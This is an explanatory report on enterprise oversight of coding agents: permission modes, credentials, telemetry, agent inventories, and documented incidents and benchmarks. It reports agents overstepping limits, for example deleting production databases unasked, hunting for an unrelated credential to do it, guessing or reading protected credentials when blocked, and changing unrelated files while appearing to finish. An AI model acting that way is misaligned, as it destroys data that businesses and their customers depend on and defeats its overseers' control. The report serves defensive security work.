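# Enterprise Oversight of Coding Agents That Can Take Destructive Actions

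## How coding agents work inside a company

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can read files, run commands and call other systems until it finishes a software task. The program, called the agent software, carries out the model's requests and applies rules about which ones are allowed. The best-known products are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot, and Cursor. Unlike a chatbot, which suggests commands for a person to run, a coding agent can run them itself with the permissions of whoever started it. A bad command may therefore delete a production database (the live data a business runs on) before anyone has read the command.

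Most professional developers now work with coding agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a maker of programming tools, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code led with 39%, ahead of Copilot (21%), Codex (16%) and Cursor (12%). Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower figures from an April poll, in which 37% of respondents used AI agents daily at work, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers, the figure was 40%. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and a few months of growth probably don't explain the gap. Even the lower figure means that a company with a software department should assume it has agents running, whether or not it bought any.

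People outside the software department also use coding agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers. On business accounts, 17.3% of the people active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

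### One task through the loop

A session is one complete run of a coding agent, including all its prompts and actions. Anthropic's *Agent loop* follows a session in which a developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a code file.

1. The agent software sends the model the request, along with standing instructions and a description of every tool the model may ask for.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a single request to do something. Here it asks to run the project's tests. So far nothing has happened on the machine, because all the model can produce is text.
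3. The agent software checks the call against its permission rules, then lets it through, refuses it or asks the developer.
4. If the call passes, the agent software runs the command and hands the output back to the model: three tests failed.
5. The model reads that output and makes its next call. It opens two files, edits one and runs the tests again. When they pass, it writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

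Step 3 matters most for oversight. The agent software performs the check, and Anthropic states that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries but don't change what Claude Code allows. When a call is refused, the model receives the rejection as the result and typically tries another approach, so a security team that finds a blocked deletion in its records should look at what the agent did next.

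The amount of work an agent does between two messages from the developer varies widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The average request took 8.8 model calls, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes, but the median request needed only two tool calls, and the busiest 1% needed 113 or more. These were researchers' own sessions, and a company's may look different. In the Claude Code sessions, most tool calls ran a shell command, read a file or edited a file. A shell command can do almost anything, so a count of tool calls by type is a poor measure of risk.

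MCP servers and subagents extend the agent's loop. An MCP server is a connector that uses the Model Context Protocol to give an agent access to another system, such as a document store, an issue tracker or a company's internal service. A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of the task. It makes its own tool calls and returns only a summary to the first agent, so the main conversation is an incomplete record of what happened.

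Developers set a permission mode to choose how often the agent software asks for approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several for Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place and blocks those it judges dangerous. Recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode. The bypass mode drops nearly all checks. Codex's Auto-review and Full Access modes are roughly equivalent to auto and bypass modes.

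Permission prompts are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The high approval rate is partly expected because most prompts concern harmless commands, and Anthropic published the figure while arguing for its classifier. Even so, an approval does not show that the user reviewed the command.

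Companies can use managed settings and telemetry to oversee coding agents themselves. Managed settings are agent settings that the company delivers centrally, for instance through the system that manages its laptops. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code they override a developer's own settings, with a few exceptions. Telemetry is the stream of activity records that the agent software sends to a collector the company chooses. Claude Code and Codex also save a log of each session to the developer's disk by default, but an agent running under the developer's account may be able to alter or delete it.

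### How long agents work unattended

Most agent runs between one human input and the next are short. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured these runs in Claude Code in spring 2026. The median run lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes, including time the agent spent waiting for other systems. In 83% of those longest runs, a person was active for at most 30% of the time.

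Johnston and colleagues found that on June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile were accumulating about 71 hours of agent work per day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. OpenAI is an unusual workplace, and about two thirds of business users elsewhere never ran two agents at the same time in the week studied. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a single run in which Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption, with full access, on an experimental project that began as an empty folder.

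All of these measurements predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default and promoted it as a way to leave agents running for hours. Long runs have probably become more common since then. Supervisors have to worry about long runs rather than short ones because a developer will not watch an agent work for four hours.

### Where agents run, and with whose credentials

The same agent can run in many places. Anthropic lists the terminal, code editors, a desktop app, its own cloud (which a developer reaches from a browser or phone), the chat service Slack, and build pipelines on GitHub and GitLab. A build pipeline automatically tests and releases code, and an agent inside one may start with no person present.

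Cloud agent sessions can start outside a developer's editor or terminal. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of GitHub Copilot's cloud agent sessions, records how each session began. Comments on a pull request, which is a proposed change to code, started 29.5% of them, and developers assigning an issue started 18.0%. Another 10.8% came through a programming interface, Copilot's chat or an integration such as Slack, and failed pipeline runs started 1.9%. Editors and terminals together accounted for less than 1%. Security software on laptops would not record an agent process in any of these sessions because the work happens on GitHub's side.

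A credential is a password, key or access token that lets its holder act on a system. On a laptop, an agent normally uses the developer's credentials without anyone deciding that it should. The agent software is an ordinary program that the developer starts, so the operating system runs it under the developer's account. Every command it launches inherits the developer's file permissions and saved logins for the code repository, the cloud provider and the database. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude Code can run any command the developer could. By default, auto mode also lets the agent read the file where a project keeps its keys and send each key to the service it belongs to. The service then records the developer's name.

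A coding agent's identity and access depend on how it is run. According to Anthropic, a member's own cloud sessions use that member's GitHub access, while features such as automatic code review act on repositories as Anthropic's GitHub app. In a build pipeline, an agent can use any keys the company has stored for that job, which may include the key used to release software to customers.

### Destructive actions

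A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something in a way that nobody can easily undo. The difficulty of undoing it is the more important part of the definition. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so a developer can reverse a bad edit in seconds. These copies cover only file changes, so they can't restore a deleted database row or reverse a bad release to customers. Recovery in those cases depends on whether the company has a recent backup that the agent could not also reach.

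Anthropic has used a scale from 0 to 10 to grade harm in real sessions. Overwriting a scratch file on the developer's own machine scores 0, and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A score of 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of its entire source code. The scale is broader than this report's definition of destructive actions, since a leak destroys nothing.

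By default, auto mode blocks destructive actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage and commands that discard a developer's unsaved changes. It also blocks the `terraform destroy` command, which tears down servers and networks that a company has set up through code, and the force push, which can overwrite the shared history of a code repository. The wording of a command is often not enough to classify it, because the same deletion can be routine in a temporary folder and do serious damage in another.

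### What an agent was asked to do and what it can do

In a hypothetical case, a developer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why the nightly sales report keeps failing. The request covers reading the report's code and perhaps correcting it. But a configuration file on the developer's laptop holds a password for the shop's production database, left over from a week on call, and that account has permission to delete tables. If the agent concludes that a damaged table is causing the failure and needs rebuilding, its command to drop the table will work, even though nobody asked for a deletion. If the account were read-only, the same command would produce an error, whatever the agent had concluded.

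Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, call the first of these the agent's mandate and the second its effective authority. This report uses the term "effective reach" for the second, meaning everything an agent can cause given its tools, credentials, network access and the blocks that are enforced. If the developer had added "stay away from production" to the request, the deletion would have been less likely, but the agent's effective reach would have been the same. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise concludes from a database incident that the possible damage depends on what the agent is able to do, and that a warning in the prompt does not reduce it.

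This gap can persist for months without causing an accident. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers on one team who had turned off approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran the command that deletes a table on a production database. Each table was a scratch copy that the developer had made shortly before, so the company lost nothing, but no control in place could have distinguished a scratch table from the customer records. The case shows why a lack of past incidents is poor evidence that an agent's access is limited. However, the case is anonymous and does not show how common such setups are, and Salomon and colleagues work for a company that sells security for coding agents.

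### The questions a security team has to answer

Oversight comes down to six questions, and the order matters, since nobody can map the reach of an agent they don't know about.

1. Who runs coding agents here, which ones, and under which accounts?
2. What did an agent do in a given session, and at whose request?
3. Which systems and data can it reach?
4. What does it cost, and what limits the spending?
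5. Which destructive actions can the company block before they take effect?
6. Once an action has gone through, what can monitoring still stop or repair?

Most companies already own tools that give a partial view of what coding agents do. Endpoint software, the security program on each laptop, records commands and may show that the agent software launched them, but it doesn't record the request behind them. On Windows, developers often work inside WSL 2, a built-in Linux environment, and Anthropic warns that Windows endpoint sensors cannot observe processes there. Identity systems list what the developer's account may do. A laptop agent uses the developer's account, so it has no entry of its own, and the list doesn't show whether a task needed a given permission. The vendor's bill measures volume in tokens, the units of text by which model use is charged, so an agent that reads code all day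 costs far more than one that deletes a database table with a single short command.

The agent vendor's records cover only what passes through the vendor's own systems. *Securing Claude Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that companies can now retrieve Claude Code session transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API. The API leaves out configuration on the developer's machine, hooks (local scripts that run at set points in the agent's loop), and anything done with another vendor's model.

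In the online shop, the database log would show a deletion under the developer's name. The endpoint record would show the command, the identity system would show that the account was allowed to run it, and the bill might rise by a few cents. Many companies collect such logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system so they can search them together. Someone would still have to match the entries by time and account, then find the session transcript, to learn that an agent had dropped the table while looking into a broken report.

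## How coding agents have destroyed data and systems

In April 2026, a small software company had an incident very similar to the hypothetical online shop's dropped table. Both the company and its hosting provider published accounts, which makes this the best-documented case so far. There is less evidence for the other incidents, and in one of them the company involved denies that AI was the cause.

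### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 25 April, its founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on the social network X. He wrote that a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

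The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent searched for a credential that would allow the deletion, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single request. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

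Crane had created that credential to add and remove web domains, and writes that Railway gave no warning that the credential could also delete storage. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the credential had the broadest access Railway offers, covering everything in the account. The two disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower one. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit credentials by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists credentials limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make it obvious which to pick.

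Even a narrower credential might not have prevented the loss. The credentials Abdelwahab lists for scripts and pipelines limit where the holder can act, but none can be limited to domain changes. If Crane's credential had to manage the live service's domains, a version restricted to that project could probably still have deleted the project's storage. The agent also called an older programming interface that deleted the volume at once, whereas Railway's dashboard would have kept it for 48 hours after deletion. Railway has since removed this difference.

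Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane calls this reply a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and can produce a plausible one whatever the real cause. The reply is more useful for the rule it quoted, which forbids destructive commands in git (the program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the storage with a request sent over the web, not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. The rule was also only an instruction to the model and did not change what the agent was able to do.

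The loss looked permanent at first. Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people were arriving to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

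Railway did recover the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that Crane and Railway both said the same. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, and the agent's request had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Some later accounts describe the data as lost, probably because they rely on Crane's first post. PocketOS was lucky, since its recovery depended on copies that its founder could not see and had not counted on.

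Reports also disagree about the date. Crane wrote on 25 April that the incident happened "yesterday" and called 23 April the day before it, which makes the date Friday 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. *Report 7311* (2026), a news article reproduced in the same database, gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Tom's Hardware reported after the recovery that it had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic, so the public record consists mostly of what Crane and Railway chose to publish.

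### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The Financial Times reported that AI tools had caused outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), summarising the press account, reports that AWS had at least two disruptions linked to its internal coding agents, which include Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. In one, an agent was troubleshooting and decided on its own to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment. The systems customers use to analyse their cloud costs were down for roughly 13 hours.

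Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the story. The company acknowledges an interruption in December and attributes it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". A role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on) granted more access than it should have. Amazon says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon calls the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It says it added safeguards after the December interruption, including mandatory peer review for production access.

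The two accounts contradict each other on the second outage and on the cause, but they conflict less on what happened in December. Amazon does not address the reported decision to delete and recreate the environment, give a duration, or deny that an agent was involved. An agent may have made a bad choice that a badly configured role allowed, in which case both accounts of the December event would be largely right. To check this, an outsider would need the role's permissions and a log of the agent's commands, and Amazon's statement includes neither.

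### Live data in the place of disposable data

On 28 July 2026, a Claude Opus 5 agent erased the database of a developer's personal project while repairing the database's structure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer had given the agent access to production. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma, a database management tool, needed a scratch database that it could wipe for the comparison. The agent gave it the live database's address, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

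Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's maker in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains why nothing stopped this. Older versions of Prisma replay every past change to the database's structure in a scratch database, which Prisma calls a shadow database. By design, Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of each run without asking. Prisma normally creates this database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so someone has to enter an address by hand. If they enter the real database's address there by mistake, planning a change erases real data. A person approving commands would have had little to warn them, since "diff" suggests a harmless comparison and the command's name doesn't include "drop" or "delete".

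Madden also describes a case in which an agent handling a request about one database field dropped 87 tables. The project's configuration file pointed at the production database. Before destroying data, such database tools often print a warning that includes the option for overriding it. To an agent trying to get a command to succeed, that looks like the next instruction. Madden has a commercial interest here, since his company is promoting a new version without these commands, but the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on that interest.

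In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The deletion reportedly went through Windows junctions, which are folders that point to another location on the disk. A command that empties a folder can follow a junction and erase files stored elsewhere. The developer has since removed the post, and the case should count as an allegation.

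A Codex user reports a comparable loss on OpenAI's forum, in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user had mapped the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders to a second drive and asked the agent to move some downloaded source code there. About 240 GB of data disappeared, including files unrelated to the project. This too is one person's account. Both cases happened on the user's own computer, where the agent needed no special credential to cause the loss.

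In July 2025, before any of these cases, an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive had to respond.

### How often this happens

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often coding agents destroy data or systems. The largest collection of cases comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products, including one for overseeing agents. Halamish and Tokarev, who work there, gathered 7,246 public reports dated between September 2023 and May 2026 from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the reports, select the relevant ones and group them,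 then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did damage with no outside attacker involved.

The 188 incidents involve AI systems in general, including stranded robotaxis and a trading agent that lost money. Some of the coding cases are complaints that users filed on GitHub, which outsiders can rarely check. Halamish and Tokarev's three categories add up to 218 incidents rather than 188, and they don't explain the difference. The most relevant group here is 65 incidents in which an agent deleted or wiped something. Halamish and Tokarev attribute these overwhelmingly to coding agents working without a confirmation step.

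Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Use of coding agents and press interest both grew quickly over the same period, so the rise does not show that individual sessions became more dangerous. The total number of cases is also hard to estimate from this count because, as Halamish and Tokarev point out, companies have good reasons to keep such failures quiet, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage.

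*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a second collection compiled without a commercial interest, supports one of Cyera's conclusions. It draws on 547 confirmed safety failures from GitHub issue trackers. The most consequential ones happened during ordinary work, when nobody was trying to misuse the agent. A security team that prepares only for attackers would therefore miss many of the most serious failures.

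### Out-of-scope actions in ordinary work

Experiments can give rates because researchers know how many times they ran the agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant experiment for destructive actions. It gave agents harmless requests and looked for actions that the user had not authorised, either explicitly or by implication. Such an action counted if it changed something or read from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder that holds login keys.

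In one scenario, the agent has to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five. It would still have passed a test of task completion, because the junk was gone.

The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials across four agent products and six models. They admitted a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without overstepping, and only if a scripted careful agent overstepped less than a scripted reckless one. Three of the models ran in all four products. The share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action was as follows:

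| Agent software | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands, an open-source agent, stops to ask before continuing, while the other three agents ran in more permissive modes. Qu and colleagues found that the same model went out of scope in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, although they excluded timed-out runs when calculating OpenHands' rates. The caution does not seem to have reduced task completion much, since OpenHands completed about 75% of tasks and the others between 70% and 74%.

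These rates don't apply directly to companies, because Qu and colleagues had switched off the permission checks and every scenario contained a trap. They also compared their automatic judge with human judgement on 50 runs. It caught every real violation, but only 76% of the runs it flagged contained one, so the rates are probably somewhat too high. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario. Many out-of-scope actions are also much milder than a deletion.

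The wording of the request also mattered. In 76 paired scenarios, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code the same task with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Removing the paragraph raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 3.9% to 15.8% and GLM-4.6's from zero to 17.1%. The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that no agent proposed an out-of-scope command once the request spelled out the scope. But the researchers had written those scope statements from the correct answers, so they were complete. A developer who does not yet know what is broken can rarely write a complete statement, and general rules like those PocketOS had are a poor substitute.

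An earlier study, *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025), looked at insecure actions instead. The researchers ran OpenHands with five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which are now old, on 93 tasks such as installing software and configuring a database. The agent took at least one insecure step in 21% of runs, though only about 2% of all steps were insecure. The true rates may be higher, because the study's detector found only 61% of the insecure steps in a hand-labelled sample and raised no false alarms.

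Few of those steps destroyed anything, but more than half exposed sensitive information, for instance by writing a database password into a script. This is still relevant to deletion because the next agent that needs access can find that password. The PocketOS agent got its access from a credential in an unrelated file.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested what agents do when something blocks their way. Across 8,868 runs with a deliberate fault, agents made unsafe requests in 167, or 1.88%. They guessed at credentials in 110 runs and tried to read protected ones in 79. These figures count attempts, including requests that the system refused. If that rate held at a company whose agents hit a few thousand obstacles a week, the company would see dozens of such attempts weekly.

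An agent can also overstep without any sign of it in the result. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents in the worst-performing set-up it tested changed unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management cases while appearing to complete their tasks. A finished task is therefore poor evidence that the agent did only what the developer asked.

### What the cases share, and whether AI was the cause

The better-described incidents began with ordinary work. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem, the AWS agent was reportedly troubleshooting, and the Opus 5 agent was repairing a database's structure. In each case, deletion either looked like a step towards the goal or was a side effect of such a step, and nobody had asked the agent to delete live data.

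The agents also already had enough access, or could find it. Railway's interface accepted the PocketOS request as it would have one from a release script, and Prisma wiped the database as instructed. No security control failed in the usual sense, because the commands were valid and the credentials worked. In the PocketOS and Opus 5 cases, the agent was also mistaken about which system it was acting on, and nothing in the command or the tool required it to check. Whether the damage lasted then depended on backups. Madden mentions another case, in which an agent deleted a hosted database and its snapshots, the stored copies meant for recovery.

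Amazon's argument fits much of this. If the PocketOS credential had allowed only domain changes, Railway would have refused the deletion whatever the agent had concluded, and a read-only account would have saved the 22 tables. A company can also change an agent's access with a predictable result, while nobody can promise that a model will never again misjudge a situation.

The argument is weaker if it means that AI made no difference. The PocketOS credential sat in its file without causing harm until an agent looked for a way to delete a volume. A developer with a credential mismatch in staging could have done the same but probably wouldn't have. Qu and colleagues provide a better test because they ran different agents through the same scenarios. In Claude Code, replacing MiniMax-M2.7 with Sonnet 4.6 raised the out-of-scope rate from 11.8% to 27.7%, with the same files and permissions. So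 the agent affects how likely damage is, within the limits set by its access. None of these studies put human developers through the same scenarios, so they can't show how much riskier an agent is than a person with the same role.

The parties to these incidents also have an interest in where the blame falls. Amazon, which sells coding agents, blames an access role. Crane, who had stored the credential, blames Cursor and Railway. Madden, whose company makes database tools, blames older tools, including the company's own, which its new version replaces. The conditions they name all existed, and removing any one of several might have prevented the loss.

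When an agent deletes something using a misconfigured role, the misconfiguration is only part of what the company's incident review should explain. Reviewers should also ask why the agent chose to delete it, and which other roles are safe only because the people who hold them know what not to touch.

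## Finding out who runs coding agents

A company can properly review a deletion by a coding agent only if it knows that an agent was involved and who started that agent. Working that out afterward is slow, so the security team should already have a list of the company's agents and the person responsible for each.

### How much unsanctioned use to expect

No independent survey of unsanctioned coding agents seems to exist. The closest is Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), which covers AI agents of every kind. It reports that 82% of organisations had discovered at least one previously unknown agent or workflow in the past year, although 68% said they had high visibility into their agents. The Alliance is a not-for-profit, but the survey was commissioned by Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents. According to The Paypers'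 *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026.

The 82% covers any unknown "agent or workflow", so it does not measure the share of companies with unsanctioned coding agents. The survey is more useful as a hint about where to look. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that unknown agents were most often found in internal automation and scripting environments, which a search of developers' laptops would not cover. In a separate Alliance survey, described in Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Respondents can report only the agents they know or suspect they have, so the true number could be quite different.

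Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 professional developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Shadow AI is already writing your code* (2026) reports that the survey found 35% of developers using personal accounts rather than work ones across the ten most popular AI tools. The share was 17% for GitHub Copilot and 52% for ChatGPT. The data is more than a year old, and some respondents were self-employed and may have had no employer's account to use. Still, a company that checks only its own licences will probably miss a sizeable minority of users.

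### Building the list

Each entry should describe one agent in one setting and list the agent software, where it runs, the account it signs in with, the credentials it acts with, and the person responsible for it. A developer who runs Claude Code on a laptop and also maintains an agent in a build pipeline would have two entries.

1. Choose the products to look for, including those the company never bought. The survey by JetBrains (2026) covers Claude Code, Cursor, JetBrains AI Assistant, Junie, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Google Antigravity, which is a reasonable starting list.
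2. Collect records from every available source for the same period, such as the last 30 days.
3. Match the records by person and then by machine. Keep everything that fails to match, because the unknown agents will be in there.
4. Name an owner for each entry. For a laptop agent, this is normally the developer. For a pipeline, it should be someone on the team that maintains it now, who may not be the person who created its key.
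5. Approve each unsanctioned agent and move it to a company account, or remove it.
6. Write down when each entry was first and last seen, and repeat the exercise regularly.

To set priorities, Salomon and colleagues treat missing evidence about an agent as a separate weakness to track only when the agent can do something consequential and the gap would prevent the company from attributing or containing it. By that test, one unattributed agent with production credentials matters more than ten on isolated test machines.

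### What each source shows

No single source covers every agent. Single sign-on, in the first row below, lets employees log in to many services with one company account.

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and single sign-on | Who may use the company's product and who has logged in to it | Actual use; sessions on API keys or personal accounts; other products |
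| Agent telemetry | Sessions, and often the person behind them | Any machine or product that does not send it |
| Endpoint software | The machine, the local user and the agent program | Cloud sessions; processes inside WSL 2 on Windows |
| Network logs | Connections from the company's network to model providers | Whether an agent or a chat application made the connection; home networks and vendors' clouds |
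| Provider bills | API keys and cloud accounts with paid use | The person, when several people share a key; personal subscriptions |
| Expense claims | Personal subscriptions that employees claim back | Free use and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves |

A licence is weak evidence of use because a company can assign licences automatically. Anthropic's *Claude Code on Console to Enterprise migration* describes how directory sync assigns them based on people's groups in the company's login system. Some people with licences may never have asked for an agent.

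A lack of telemetry is just as hard to interpret. Claude Code exports nothing to the company until someone turns export on, and Anthropic documents several ways data can go missing after that. A settings file in a code repository can turn off event export for anyone working in it, unless managed settings or the developer's own environment already determine whether export is on. If the company uses a script to authenticate to its collector and the script fails, the collector receives nothing until the script works again. Desktop app sessions are labeled differently from terminal sessions, so a dashboard that filters on the terminal label will omit them.

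On Windows laptops, both endpoint software and telemetry can miss a coding agent running inside WSL 2. Claude Code can send the same telemetry from inside WSL 2 as from outside it, which should make up for what Windows endpoint software cannot observe there. But by default, according to Anthropic, an agent inside WSL reads device-level managed settings only from a Linux folder, so it will not send telemetry if the company turned it on only through the Windows registry or a Windows settings file.

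Network logs have a similar problem with cloud providers. Traffic to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, goes to Amazon's addresses, so it can be hard to separate from a company's other AWS traffic.

Companies with a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can also check an Anthropic administration page that lists the GitHub organisations and personal accounts linked to their Claude organisation. When an employee connects GitHub to Claude, their personal account can be linked too if Anthropic's GitHub app is already installed on it. Only someone with the Owner role can open the page, so a security team with the Admin role has to ask an Owner for the list.

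### How sign-in decides whose name appears

The way a developer signs in to Claude Code determines whether the company can connect an event to a person.

When someone uses a Claude account, each telemetry event includes the account's email address and identifiers for the account and the organisation. The organisation identifier also helps the company detect personal accounts. If the company turns telemetry on through its device management system, a session under a personal account on a company laptop should also send events, with an organisation identifier that isn't the company's. Settings delivered through Anthropic's servers would not apply to that session, because they reach only people who have signed in to the company's organisation.

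An API key is a credential that lets a program use the model directly, with usage billed to the key's owner. Sessions that use a key, or that run through Bedrock or the equivalent services from Google and Microsoft, have no Claude account attached. Anthropic states that events from these sessions contain only installation and session identifiers. The security team could tell that the same installation had made ten deletions, but not whose laptop it was on, because events do not include the machine's name either.

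The company can fill this gap by attaching its own labels to each user's events through managed settings or a script that launches Claude Code. If a label contains a space, Claude Code drops all the custom labels without reporting an error, so "Ana Ruiz" would leave the record anonymous, while "ana.ruiz" would work. A label is also weaker evidence than a login because it shows only what someone wrote in a settings file or script.

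A gateway provides a verified name. When developers sign in through the Claude apps gateway, which is made by Anthropic and hosted by the company itself, events include the email address and group memberships from the company's own login system. Claude Code applies this identity last, so a custom label cannot replace it. Events logged before the developer signs in stay anonymous. For a company that has to use Bedrock, a gateway is probably the best way to reliably link events to developers, though it means running another server.

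Developers may not be signed in the way they think they are. When a developer moves from an API key to a company account, an old key in a shell profile or settings file silently overrides the new login. Anthropic warns that the login appears to succeed while usage is still billed to the old account. The telemetry then shows an installation without an email address, and the developer's licence looks unused. A managed setting can restrict sign-in to the company's organisation, after which Claude Code will not start until the developer removes the old key. Anthropic recommends delivering this setting directly to the device, since settings from its servers arrive too late to prevent a first login to the wrong account.

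Claude Tag lets people call on Claude from a Slack channel, where it works under a single identity that belongs to the whole organisation. Anthropic advises against using the user fields to identify who made a request, so an investigator would need to find the Slack message that started the session. Companies can also overlook these sessions, because telemetry settings delivered through Anthropic's servers don't reach them. An administrator has to turn on telemetry in the cloud environment where the sessions run.

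### Agents with nobody at the keyboard

A build pipeline cannot log in interactively, so somebody has to store a credential for it. Anthropic gives companies two options for Claude Code. They can keep API keys for automation, but that usage appears only in the reporting for the Console organisation, the older type of account. Or an employee can sign in to the company's organisation, generate a long-lived credential and store it in the pipeline. The usage then appears in the company's main account, but the credential comes from one employee's login, so the list should name both that employee and the pipeline's current owner.

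These credentials can keep working after the people who created them leave. Removing a developer from a Console organisation revokes their login and disables their key for the Claude Code workspace, but API keys they created in other workspaces stay active. Someone has to find and disable those keys separately. Before disabling a key, they should check whether a pipeline depends on it, because the only person who knew may have left.

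Scheduled tasks in Anthropic's cloud can belong to an employee or to an agent identity that the company has set up. Anthropic says that unlinking a GitHub account from the Claude organisation turns off the agent identity's scheduled tasks on that account's repositories but leaves employees' own tasks on. An administrator who relies on unlinking to stop all scheduled tasks could therefore leave some agents running.

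Subagents do not need separate entries, since they run within a session that already has an owner. In recent versions of Claude Code, each subagent's events include its identifier and that of any subagent that started it. An investigator can therefore trace a deletion by a subagent back to the session, provided the session has a name attached.

### A person's identity or the agent's own

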